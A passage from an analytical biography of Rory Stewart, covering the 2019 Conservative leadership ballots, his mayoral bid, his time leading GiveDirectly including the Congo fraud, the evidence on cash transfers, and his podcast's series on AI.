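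Leavers had good reasons to dislike this. The Commons had rejected the agreement three times, by 230, 149 and 58 votes, and it was not obvious how Stewart would win enough votes to pass it. Many Leavers also thought that the EU would concede more if Britain might really walk away. The party was also losing voters to rivals who wanted to leave at once. Esther McVey, another candidate, said that it would be "political suicide" not to leave at the earliest opportunity.

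Remainers could object that Stewart was helping to carry out a policy he had voted against. Sam Gyimah, who also briefly ran for the leadership, wanted a referendum on the agreement, with staying in the EU as an option. A citizens' assembly looks weak by comparison, because it would consult a small group instead of the whole electorate, and MPs could ignore its answer. Stewart later saw another problem, telling Smart in *The Unlikely Party Animal* in January 2021 that an assembly needs "a very unusual degree of good faith" from the people who present the evidence to it. Such people would have been hard to find in Britain in 2019.

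### The walks and the ballots

Stewart spent most of the first stage of the contest on walks around the country, although only MPs vote at that stage and candidates normally spend it courting them. He announced on social media where he would be and posted films of himself talking to whoever turned up. The films, known as RoryWalks, did well online, and his pop-up meetings drew large crowds. In April the New Statesman's diary had joked that his only supporter was himself. By mid-June he had several senior supporters, including the former chancellor Kenneth Clarke, the justice secretary David Gauke, who had been his boss when he was prisons minister, and David Lidington, May's deputy.

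The walks could help him only if MPs took his popularity as a sign that he would win elections, and the polls gave them little reason to. Heppell and colleagues cite a YouGov poll in which 6% of the public thought he would make a good prime minister and 13% a bad one. That was the joint best balance in the field, well ahead of Boris Johnson's, but mainly because four people in five had no opinion of him. Among party members, 62% said they would be unhappy with Stewart as leader, against 19% for Johnson, so he would almost certainly have lost the second stage if he had reached it.

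On 13 June he won 19 votes, two more than he needed. Three days later Channel 4 held a debate, which Johnson declined to attend. An Opinium survey of viewers made Stewart the winner, and the Daily Telegraph's Michael Deacon wrote that he got more applause than anyone else. On 18 June he had 37 votes, the biggest gain of any candidate. The next day he had 27 and was out. The full results, from Heppell and colleagues, were:

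| Candidate | 13 June | 18 June | 19 June | 20 June (fourth ballot) | 20 June (fifth ballot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boris Johnson, former foreign secretary | 114 | 126 | 143 | 157 | 160 |
| Jeremy Hunt, foreign secretary | 43 | 46 | 54 | 59 | 77 |
| Michael Gove, environment secretary | 37 | 41 | 51 | 61 | 75 |
| Sajid Javid, home secretary | 23 | 33 | 38 | 34 | – |
| Rory Stewart, international development secretary | 19 | 37 | 27 | – | – |
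| Dominic Raab, former Brexit secretary | 27 | 30 | – | – | – |
| Matt Hancock, health secretary (withdrew) | 20 | – | – | – | – |
| Andrea Leadsom, former leader of the Commons | 11 | – | – | – | – |
| Mark Harper, former chief whip | 10 | – | – | – | – |
| Esther McVey, former work and pensions secretary | 9 | – | – | – | – |
| Spoilt ballots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

### Why his vote fell

Losing ten votes in a day was embarrassing, but it may not have decided the result. Javid, just above him, had 38 votes, so Stewart would still have come last if he had kept all 37 of his, unless some of the MPs who left him had gone to Javid. He needed new supporters, and Bush (2019), in *Boris Johnson storms ahead as Rory Stewart crumbles in third Conservative ballot*, doubted there were any. Raab's 30 votes were the main ones available, and they came largely from MPs who wanted the hardest possible Brexit.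 One MP told Bush that Stewart had reached "peak wet", "wet" being old party slang for a moderate.

Ten MPs abandoned Stewart, though he had told the BBC (2019) on his way to vote that he expected them to stay. The obvious explanation is the BBC's debate two hours after the second ballot, which Johnson did attend and 5.5 million people watched. Stewart called his own performance "lacklustre", but Conservatives disagreed about what he had done wrong. Forsyth, in *Rory Stewart's bad debate leads to his elimination from the Tory leadership*, blamed him for attacking all the other candidates instead of just Johnson, when MPs already felt that his campaign was damaging the party. A former supporter of Raab told The Guardian (*Tory leadership race*) that colleagues had kept Stewart in the contest to see him take on Johnson, and that he had tried to act the statesman instead. An ally said other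 MPs had texted Stewart asking him to tone down his attacks, which made him doubt his strategy. He seems to have displeased both the MPs who wanted fewer attacks and those who had backed him to take on Johnson.

The best evidence is from a former minister who told The Guardian that he voted for Stewart on 18 June to see him confront Johnson, then switched to Gove. He is a single anonymous source, but his reasoning explains both the rise and the fall in Stewart's vote. It also fits Bush's *Rory Stewart's performance in the Tory leadership election should trouble Boris Johnson*, published the day after the vote. Bush thought that most of Hancock's 20 supporters moved to Stewart after Hancock withdrew, and that many left again after the debate.

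Some of Raab's supporters suspected that Johnson's campaign had lent Stewart votes on 18 June to eliminate Raab, a rival for the votes of committed Leavers, and had taken them back the next day. Bush pointed out that Raab had fallen three votes short of the required 33 and would have gone out however well Stewart did. Johnson's campaign could still have lent votes, because it could not have known Raab's total in advance. If everyone had reached 33, the last-placed candidate would have gone out, and extra votes for Stewart might then have mattered. But nobody produced evidence that any votes were lent.

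Stewart suggested that "dark arts" by Johnson's team may have cost him support, according to *Tory leadership result* (Kentish, 2019). He offered no proof, and after the result he admitted that he didn't understand where the votes had gone. The same suspicions arose the next day, when Gove missed the final by two votes. Johnson's aide Conor Burns then told The Herald that Johnson had instructed his supporters to vote only for him.

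Stewart's talks with Gove probably did him more harm. On the morning of the third ballot, he said on BBC television that he and Gove were "talking about combining forces" against Johnson, as PoliticsHome reported in *Rory Stewart in talks with Michael Gove about 'combining forces' in Tory leadership race*. Gove's team rejected any joint ticket with Stewart at the top, according to the BBC's *Tory leadership race*. Discussing a merger a few hours before the vote gave Stewart's supporters a reason to think he expected to lose. On his podcast in 2022, Stewart claimed that Gove had deliberately wasted his time to help Johnson. The only evidence for this is Stewart's word, and it seems doubtful because Gove was five votes behind Hunt that morning in the race to face Johnson and had good reason to want Stewart's supporters for himself.

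Stewart's explanation on the night was that his warnings about no deal were "truths people weren't quite ready to hear", according to the BBC's *Tory leadership contest*. That may explain why most Conservative MPs never voted for him, but it can't explain why ten MPs voted for him on Tuesday and not on Wednesday, since they had heard the same warnings both days.

### Losing the whip

Johnson beat Hunt among the members by 92,153 votes to 46,656 and became prime minister on 24 July. Stewart, who had said in May that he would not serve under Johnson, resigned from the cabinet the same day.

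On 3 September he and 20 other Conservative MPs voted to let the Commons take control of its timetable from the government, so that it could pass a law against a no-deal Brexit. The motion passed by 328 votes to 301 and would have failed if the 21 had voted against it. Johnson withdrew the whip from all of them. They included Clarke, Gauke and Nicholas Soames, who had all backed Stewart for leader, but Lidington and several of Stewart's other backers did not rebel. Stewart is the only source for the claim that he learned of his expulsion by text message while collecting GQ magazine's award for politician of the year.

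The new law required Johnson to ask the EU for more time, and Britain did not leave on 31 October as he had promised. Stewart had been right that no deal was "undeliverable", at least in that Parliament, but he had been wrong to say that the EU would not offer another agreement. Johnson got one in October by accepting customs checks between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, which May had refused to do. Britain left on those terms on 31 January 2020.

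On 3 October Stewart appeared at Letters Live, a show where performers read letters aloud, and read one in which an Eton housemaster accused the young Johnson of "a gross failure of responsibility". He announced that he had resigned from the Conservatives and would give up his seat at the next election. Later that month, after Stewart had left the party, Johnson gave the whip back to ten of the 21 rebels.

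### Running for mayor of London

The day after he left the party, Stewart announced he would run for mayor of London as an independent. His main opponents were Sadiq Khan, the Labour mayor, and Shaun Bailey, the Conservative candidate. Lloyd (2023), in *Rory Stewart still doesn't know who he is*, describes the campaign as an attempt to win real power from the centre ground. Under the voting system, Londoners marked a first and a second choice, and if nobody won outright, second choices helped to decide between the top two. A centrist whom both Labour and Conservative voters could tolerate might win, but only if he finished ahead of the Labour or Conservative candidate on first choices.

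Stewart planned to walk through all 32 London boroughs. In February 2020 he also asked Londoners to put him up for the night, so that they could "show me the city through their eyes", and by the middle of the month 2,000 had offered. The National, a Scottish newspaper, called it a "bizarre campaign trick". Stewart had got to know rural Asia this way, but staying with all 2,000 hosts, one a night, would have taken more than five years. The request was more useful as publicity than as a way to meet an electorate of millions.

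The walks also led to the worst embarrassment of his campaign. In a talk about his use of social media, he described three men he had met in Brick Lane, in east London, as "sort of minor gangsters". Two of them belonged to Hare Squead, an Irish rap group. The men were black, and politicians including the Labour MPs Dawn Butler, David Lammy and Diane Abbott accused him of racism. He apologised the next day, writing "I was wrong". The stereotype was especially awkward because he had presented the walks as a way of listening to people.

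In March 2020 the government postponed the election for a year because of Covid-19, and Stewart withdrew on 6 May. He said that the pandemic had made it "impossible" to campaign, and that he could not ask unpaid volunteers to carry on for another year or compete with the Labour and Conservative budgets for that long. These reasons are plausible, since a candidate can't sleep in strangers' homes during a lockdown and an independent has no party to pay his staff. Because he withdrew, nobody knows how many of the people who watched his films would have voted for him. He has stood in only three public elections, all in Penrith and The Border.

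## After Parliament: cash aid, teaching, the podcast and AI

In April 2022, a month after he and Alastair Campbell launched *The Rest Is Politics*, Stewart went to Rwanda to look at a charity that gives money to poor people. By the end of August he was running it. Since then he has combined the podcast with another job, first in aid and later in universities.

### GiveDirectly

GiveDirectly, an American charity, gives poor households unconditional cash transfers, which they can spend as they choose. By June 2023 it had paid out $670 million to 1.45 million people. Some programmes pay a lump sum of up to about $1,000, and others pay monthly. In one Liberian village recipients get $40 a month for at least three years.

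The charity sends the money by mobile phone. Its staff take a census of a village and register the households that qualify. Most recipients have no SIM card, so the charity gives them one. They normally take it to an independent agent, who registers it in their name, and they protect it with a PIN. After an audit, the charity pays straight into the SIM, which works like a bank account. The owner can pay a shop by text message or collect banknotes from an agent. A second audit and a phone call then check that the right person was paid. Stewart said that in the best programmes $91 to $93 of every $100 donated arrives.

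As an aid minister, Stewart had opposed giving poor people cash. He thought taxpayers would never accept it, and he worried that recipients would spend the money on alcohol or a hopeless business, according to Positive News' *The surprisingly simple solution to poverty that is changing lives*. In a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Rory Stewart on GiveDirectly and Massively Scaling Cash Transfers*, he gave a less flattering reason. DFID employed specialists in health, nutrition and education who could take more than a year to design a single programme. If poor people did better with cash, he said, it was "slightly doubtful whether any of us were required at all".

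He changed his mind in Rwanda, where Michael Faye, one of the charity's founders, showed him its work. Devex's *GiveDirectly taps former UK global development minister as new chief* reported that he was soon calling himself an "apostle" for cash. While in Rwanda, he also praised the charity on his podcast, in remarks transcribed in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Rory Stewart discusses GiveDirectly on The Rest Is Politics*.

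His favourite example of the alternative to cash is a school sanitation project that DFID had funded through a United Nations agency. It cost $40,000 and produced two latrines, worth about $1,000 each, and five red plastic buckets. The rest went on engineers, surveys and studies. He contrasted it with a typical Rwandan village that receives $100,000 in cash. Within about three months, he said, the share of homes with electricity rises from 40% to 80%, everybody has a latrine and more children are in school. He estimated that an aid agency would need at least a million dollars to achieve the same, but that figure is a guess, and choosing a badly run project for the comparison favours cash. Still, he had a good explanation for why cash might do better. One family needs school fees and the family next door needs medicine, and no survey could identify those needs as cheaply as letting the families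 spend the money themselves.

### The evidence on cash

Economists have tested cash transfers in hundreds of studies, so Stewart did not have to rely on his own stories. In one of the largest, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. It made the payments between 2014 and 2017, according to KSJD's *Cash payments cut infant mortality in rural Kenya by half* (2025). The University of Oxford's *Study Finds Giving Pregnant Women Cash Transfers Cuts Infant Mortality in Half* estimates that the sum was around 75% of a household's annual income.

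The trial covered 653 villages, and the researchers chose at random which would receive money, so the others served as a comparison. They also followed the neighbours who got nothing. The transfers came to more than 15% of the local economy, which could have pushed up prices and left everybody else poorer. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, 2022) reported that prices barely rose, and that other households and local firms gained too, because recipients spent money with them. Each dollar added about $2.50 to the local economy.

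In a follow-up, *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected data on more than 100,000 births in the area. The transfers reduced deaths before the age of one by 48% and before the age of five by 45%. Mothers ate better, worked about half as much around the time of the birth and were much more likely to have the baby in hospital. The benefit faded quickly if the money came more than three months from the birth. A single payment to a whole village therefore mainly protects babies born around that time, and a programme meant to save infants would do better to pay pregnant women. The fall in deaths was also concentrated in families whose spending rose little, probably because they had used the money to rest and get care. The same transfer may therefore not both make a household better off and make a birth safer.

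It is less clear how long the gains last. Stewart cited a study in Uganda by the economist Chris Blattman, in which young people received about $350 each to start businesses. Their advantage over the comparison group had shrunk after nine years but reappeared after twelve, perhaps because they had bought assets that helped them during the pandemic. Stewart acknowledged that the grants came with some conditions, so they differed somewhat from the cash aid he was recommending.

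Even if cash works, other aid may work better. GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar, rates GiveDirectly highly but has found health programmes up to ten times as cost-effective. Stewart replied that GiveWell puts a heavy weight on saving lives, whereas DFID's priority was extreme poverty. The Kenyan results, which came out after he had left the job, make that contrast less sharp. He also argued that GiveWell's favourites could absorb only a few hundred million dollars a year, while he had about $20 billion a year to spend at DFID and the world spends some $170 billion on aid. He had faced the problem of scale at Turquoise Mountain, when the World Bank asked him to repeat its work in 300 Afghan towns. He couldn't, because the work depended on relationships in two city blocks of Kabul.

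The point about scale is a good argument for spending most of a very large budget on cash. It does not apply to a donor with a thousand dollars, or explain why a government shouldn't fill the gaps in the malaria programmes first. Stewart conceded that governments could easily do so. He told Positive News that only 2% of official aid was cash and that the right figure was 60% or 70%, which would still leave plenty for bed nets.

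Stewart wanted to prove that cash aid could end poverty across a whole country. In Devex's *Give me $1B and I'll end poverty in a whole country*, he asked for $1 billion, and by 2023 he was talking of two or three billion. At $1,000 a household, $1 billion would reach at most a million households. Nobody knew whether prices would stay flat when millions of people received money at once, and a nationwide programme would leave no comparison group. Stewart's answer was "you just have to have some courage".

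This is surprising from someone who called himself a Burkean and had spent 2009 warning Americans against an enormous plan for a poor country. The plans differ, though, because cash leaves the decisions to the people who live there. Stewart said he would lose his enthusiasm "quite rapidly" if a national programme did not produce a large and lasting fall in poverty. Even in the worst case, he thought, millions of people would be better off than before.

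### The Congo fraud and his departure

Some people in the Democratic Republic of Congo ended up worse off. GiveDirectly had set aside about $7 million for some 5,000 families in South Kivu, in the east of the country, each of which was to get $392 and then $40 a month for two years. Because the region was remote and violent, the charity let its own staff register recipients' SIM cards so that recipients didn't have to travel to an agent. Some of the staff kept the registered cards and put different ones in the recipients' phones. When payments began in late August 2022, the money went to the thieves. They had recruited colleagues in every department, including the auditors and the call centre that should have picked up complaints.

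New auditors found signs of the scheme in January 2023, and the charity stopped payments and made the theft public that June. GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023) gives the final loss as just under $1.2 million, of which the charity had recovered $11,500. The charity said the loss was 0.8% of the money it had delivered worldwide in 2022. That is a low rate for an aid organisation, but the thieves took the payments of 1,900 families, more than a third of those in the programme.

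The New Humanitarian's *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts* describes what happened to some of them. A mother of six gave up her job carrying crates and borrowed money to start a business, expecting to repay it from the transfers. When they didn't arrive, the lender took her phone and the title to the family's land, and her husband left. Eight of the twelve victims interviewed described debts, lost property or broken relationships. Several also denied that the trip to an agent was dangerous. GiveDirectly promised to pay the missing transfers but would not compensate for other losses. It restarted payments in stages from February 2024.

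Charlie Goldsmith, a consultant who has run cash programmes, defended the charity and thought that many organisations would not have noticed the theft. Stewart can't have had much to do with the origins of the theft, since the staff had switched the cards before he became president on 29 August 2022. He often argued for cash aid by saying that sending it by phone cuts out corrupt officials and village headmen, but the theft showed that the money still has to pass through the charity's own employees.

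As president, he spent much of his time urging governments, philanthropists and the effective altruism movement to support cash aid. Effective altruists try to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. The charity credited him with reaching formal agreements with several African governments, expanding its climate programme and delivering a record amount of money, but did not mention a national programme.

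GiveDirectly (2023) announced on 8 September 2023 that Stewart would become a senior adviser and hand over to Samuel Mwale, a member of its Kenyan board, by the end of October. He had been president for just over a year. He had moved from Jordan to London, and said he could no longer combine a full-time job and constant travel with his family and his other work. The charity had disclosed the fraud three months earlier, but nothing suggests that this was why he stepped down. His explanation is credible, since he published *Politics on the Edge* the same month and was making several podcast episodes a week.

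Stewart, still an adviser to the charity, continued to argue for cash aid. In *Cash is king for lifting people out of poverty, says ex-UK minister* (Adegoke, 2024), he recommended single payments of around $1,000 over smaller monthly ones, because people can use a lump sum to repair a house or start a business.

### Yale and the London School of Economics

Stewart's academic posts draw more on experience of government than on research. He became a fellow of Yale's Jackson Institute in September 2020 and taught politics, international relations and grand strategy, the study of how states match their long-term aims to limited means. He flew in to lecture while he lived in Jordan. In January 2024 Yale made him its first Brady-Johnson professor of the practice of grand strategy, and he helped direct the programme of the same name.

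On 9 September 2026 the London School of Economics appointed him professor in practice in its international relations department. He will use teaching and public events to connect what students learn about international relations with how governments make policy, according to LSE's *Rory Stewart appointed Professor in Practice in the Department of International Relations* (2026). He keeps a link with Yale.

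### *The Rest Is Politics*

Goalhanger, the former footballer Gary Lineker's company, produces the podcast. Stewart and Campbell normally discuss the news in one episode a week and answer listeners' questions in another, with extra episodes when a minister resigns or a government falls. According to Positive News, the podcast topped Apple's podcast chart almost every week in its first year. It had reached numbered episode 594 by 3 December 2026. An American edition with other presenters began in April 2024, and Channel 4 hired Stewart and Campbell for its coverage of that year's general election.

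The podcast's promise is to "disagree agreeably". Stewart and Campbell come from opposite parties but have more in common than their parties suggest. Both voted to stay in the European Union, detested Boris Johnson's government and fell out with their parties in 2019. Labour expelled Campbell in May for voting Liberal Democrat, and Johnson withdrew the whip from Stewart a few months later. Listeners can learn from them how to argue politely, but will hear less from people who voted for Brexit or for Johnson.

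Stewart and Alastair Campbell interview guests in a separate series, *Leading*, which began in January 2023. It grew out of interviews on their main podcast with Tony Blair, Keir Starmer and William Hague. In February 2025 they interviewed Ahmed al-Sharaa, who had just taken power in Syria.

Stewart's best-known mistake as a commentator was his confident forecast that Kamala Harris would win the American presidential election of November 2024. Donald Trump won all seven swing states and the most votes nationally, and Stewart admitted he had been wrong. The polls had shown a very close race, so plenty of sensible people expected Harris to win, but the polls gave Stewart no grounds for confidence. As with his 2009 forecast about the Taliban, he seems to have known that politics is hard to predict but to have let this temper his forecast very little.

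Around the midterm elections of November 2026, he travelled through Ohio's factory towns and into the Appalachian hills, the region associated with Vice President JD Vance, and made an episode about the trip. Travelling like this is closer to how he worked in Asia and Cumbria, and it suits him better than forecasting.

### The series on artificial intelligence

Stewart had a practical interest in AI before he made programmes about it. At GiveDirectly he praised a system the charity had used in Togo during the pandemic to find poor people quickly. The software estimated who was poorest from how people used their phones, including whom they called, where they were and how much they spent. The government could then pay them by phone within days. He told Hear This Idea that the results were comparable to those of an hour-long household survey, which can take a year to carry out across a country.

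He was a little too enthusiastic. According to the *Nature* article he was referring to, the method missed fewer poor people than choosing the poorest districts would have, but more than a full register of households would have. But Togo had no such register, and people needed the money at once. The speed was probably worth some errors, although such a system can't identify anybody without a phone.

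On 12 December 2025 Stewart began a series on AI for the podcast's paying members, with The Rest Is Politics' *How Will AI Change The World?* (2025). His co-presenter was Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had advised the government and written its AI action plan, which called for far more computing capacity in Britain and the use of AI throughout its public services. The first episode covered work, incomes and whether the AI boom was a bubble. The producers wrote in its description that investment in AI had grown a billion-fold in twelve years. This can't be true of money, since even $100 would have grown to $100 billion. It is roughly true of the computing used to train the largest models, which may be what they meant.

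The guests disagreed about how worried people should be. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to invent modern AI, appeared in The Rest Is Politics' *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) on 15 January. He now warns that machines more capable than people could escape human control. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave the sceptical case in The Rest Is Politics' *What If the AI Revolution Isn’t Real?*. He expects AI to change the economy slowly, as electricity did, because businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology. Both can be partly right, since a technology might spread slowly through offices and still be dangerous in a laboratory or an army. On 5 March, Stewart and Clifford discussed warfare and Europe's reliance on American AI companies in The Rest Is Politics' *The Future of Warfare* (2026).

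Stewart's own opinions are less clear than his guests'. Goalhanger sold the full episodes to members and advertised them with questions, such as whether to keep building AI if there is "even a 1% chance" that it could destroy humanity. The advertisements do not show his answers to these questions, what regulation he would support, or whether the interviews changed his mind during 2026.

Dependence on other countries clearly interested him. LSE's *Weaponising dependency* (2026) announced a public lecture he was due to give on 14 October 2026 about how governments use trade, finance, energy and technology as weapons against each other. The subject fits his earlier work, since he had watched Afghanistan's government survive on American support and collapse without it. But the announcement covers far more than AI and gives LSE's summary of the subject, not his conclusions, so it is not evidence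 of his policy on American AI firms.

### December 2026

At the end of 2026 Stewart was teaching at LSE and presenting the podcast, and he belonged to no party. Cumbria is due to elect its first mayor in May 2027. While promoting *Middleland*, he told interviewers "let's see" about running, and he does not seem to have said anything more definite since.

As mayor he would have some money and legal power to use locally, which would address one of his main complaints about being an MP. He is well known in the north and east of the county, where he won three elections, but he won them as a Conservative. As an independent he would also need votes in Carlisle, Barrow and the old industrial towns on the west coast, which he never represented. He would also have to give up some of his other work, as his year at GiveDirectly showed.
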